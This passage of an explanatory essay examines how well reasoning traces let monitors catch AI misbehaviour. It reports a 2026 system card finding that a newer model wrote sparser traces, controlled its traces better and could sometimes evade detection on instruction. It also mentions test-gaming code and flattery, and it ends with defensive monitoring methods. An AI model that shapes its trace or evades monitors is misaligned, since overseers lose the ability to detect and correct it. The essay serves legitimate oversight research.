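Propagation does help with prediction, though, because a reader can foresee the behaviour of a model that follows its written steps. The pessimistic conclusion is about prevention, and the experiment didn't include a monitor or measure how quickly one could respond. Errors with only one or two steps left propagated 19.7% of the time, while those with nine or more steps left propagated 41.0% of the time. Many of the errors that spread therefore left a monitor several steps in which to act.

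How quickly a monitor must catch an error depends on where in the process it runs. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors that can block a response, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review. If such a monitor reads the whole trace before the answer goes out, it doesn't matter how early the error occurred. Speed matters mainly for agents that act while they reason, since a wrong step may already have changed a file or sent a message by the time the monitor catches it.

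A more serious weakness in the argument from necessity is that it covers only the reasoning a model can't do without writing it down. A coding agent may need a long trace to write a program but no trace to decide to cut a corner. METR expects simple behaviour, such as flattering the user or weighing a job applicant's ethnicity, to remain hard to detect. Korbak and colleagues add that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with important tasks.

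According to the essay on nudged reasoning, a hidden aim can favour a sentence only if the model can tell, without writing anything, that the sentence serves that aim. This is somewhat reassuring because it should make elaborate schemes difficult, though many small nudges over a series of decisions could still do harm. The essay doesn't measure how much a model can judge without writing.

### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

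The reassurance from difficult tasks also depends on how much a model can do without writing a trace, which varies between models. The best recent evidence is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released in September with the company's new flagship model.

OpenAI used a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In each test, one model does a task, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what happened, and a grader's label serves as the correct answer. Some questions are about whether a planted hint influenced the first model's answer. Others are about which steps that model took on a problem with few valid solutions, or whether its output has some property, such as containing code that games its tests.

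The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or both. In general, longer traces made monitoring easier, and monitors that could read the trace did much better than those limited to actions. Astra's results, compared with those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, were:

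| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the gap for traces arose because Astra wrote less. Its traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they tended to omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long traces of equal length. It remained in a test on health questions where a patient's stated opinion had shifted Astra's answers. The reasons in those traces appeared unrelated to the opinion, much as one would expect from the essay on nudged reasoning.

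In the same tests, the monitor wrongly suspected GPT-5.6 Sol on some impossible coding tasks because its traces contained temporary hacks that the model reversed before finishing the code. These false alarms about abandoned plans resemble the ones from repaired arithmetic, so looking for intentions doesn't remove the problem.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release describes the finding as a decrease in monitorability. It reports that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

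That limit is moving, as Astra could do many more tasks without a trace than earlier models could. The system card cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. The argument from necessity, even if correct, may therefore cover fewer tasks with each new model. A model that can do more without writing may also be able to repair more errors without writing, although OpenAI didn't test this.

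OpenAI also measured how well models can control their traces by asking them to reason in a certain style or avoid certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with more control over its trace could more easily shape it for a reader. Astra's control, unlike that of earlier models, grew markedly during reinforcement learning.

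Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that traces might not stay readable. They thought scaling up outcome-based training could weaken the traces' link to ordinary language, and that scoring traces directly could make them less faithful. They also warned that rewarding answers could put indirect pressure on traces, because the same network writes both. Another risk they named was new designs that let models reason without words.

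OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct scoring of traces doesn't explain Astra's increased control over its trace. If so, OpenAI's favoured policy of leaving the trace unscored isn't enough to keep it informative. This doesn't show that the outcome reward was responsible, because OpenAI reports no otherwise identical model trained with a different reward, and indirect pressure remains possible. OpenAI found that control over the trace increased along with the ability to work without one, and it is still looking for the cause.

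### What a careful monitor can do

Before relying on traces, a monitor should test whether the model at hand needs them for the task. The simplest check is to have the model answer without a trace, as METR and OpenAI did. If it can solve Janet's problem that way, the presence or absence of errors in its trace is only weak evidence of whether something is wrong. If its accuracy collapses, the model needs the trace to solve the task.

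Inserting errors at several points shows which kinds of steps the answer depends on. Cutting the trace short shows whether the answer was settled before the later steps. Developers need to repeat these tests after further training, as the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra shows.

To decide how seriously to take a flagged error, a monitor needs to know how often the model silently repairs its own mistakes on similar tasks. Repair rates for errors that researchers inserted could lead the monitor to take flagged errors far too lightly. On tasks where the trace matters little, METR suggests making the unwanted behaviour harder. For example, a model may be able to lie without any written reasoning, but if a monitor questions two copies of it separately, both have to settle on the same lie.

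Monitors can check the text of a trace against the agent's actions. In a test of sabotage in OpenAI's own code, monitors that could see actions did significantly better than those that saw only the trace. A monitor built for that test, which saw everything and was designed to miss as few cases as possible, missed almost none. OpenAI's production system, which also ranks alerts by urgency, sometimes gave such cases too low a priority. The *SecondChance* results are a reason to inspect the files, accounts and records an agent has touched, even after it completes its task.

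Internal signals can provide information that is missing from both the text and the actions. Error probes can flag a suspicious step even when the text never mentions a problem. They are much worse at predicting whether the model will recover, so they are better suited to choosing traces for review than to deciding which ones to stop.

Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if sampling the model again takes little compute. Resampling also allows a direct test of a suspicious step. If a trace contains 3 + 4 = 6, the monitor can change the 6 to 7, delete what follows and let the model continue several times, then do the same with the 6 left in place. If nearly all the continuations end at 18 dollars either way, the error can be left alone. If those with the 6 often end at 20, the step is worth correcting before the answer goes out.
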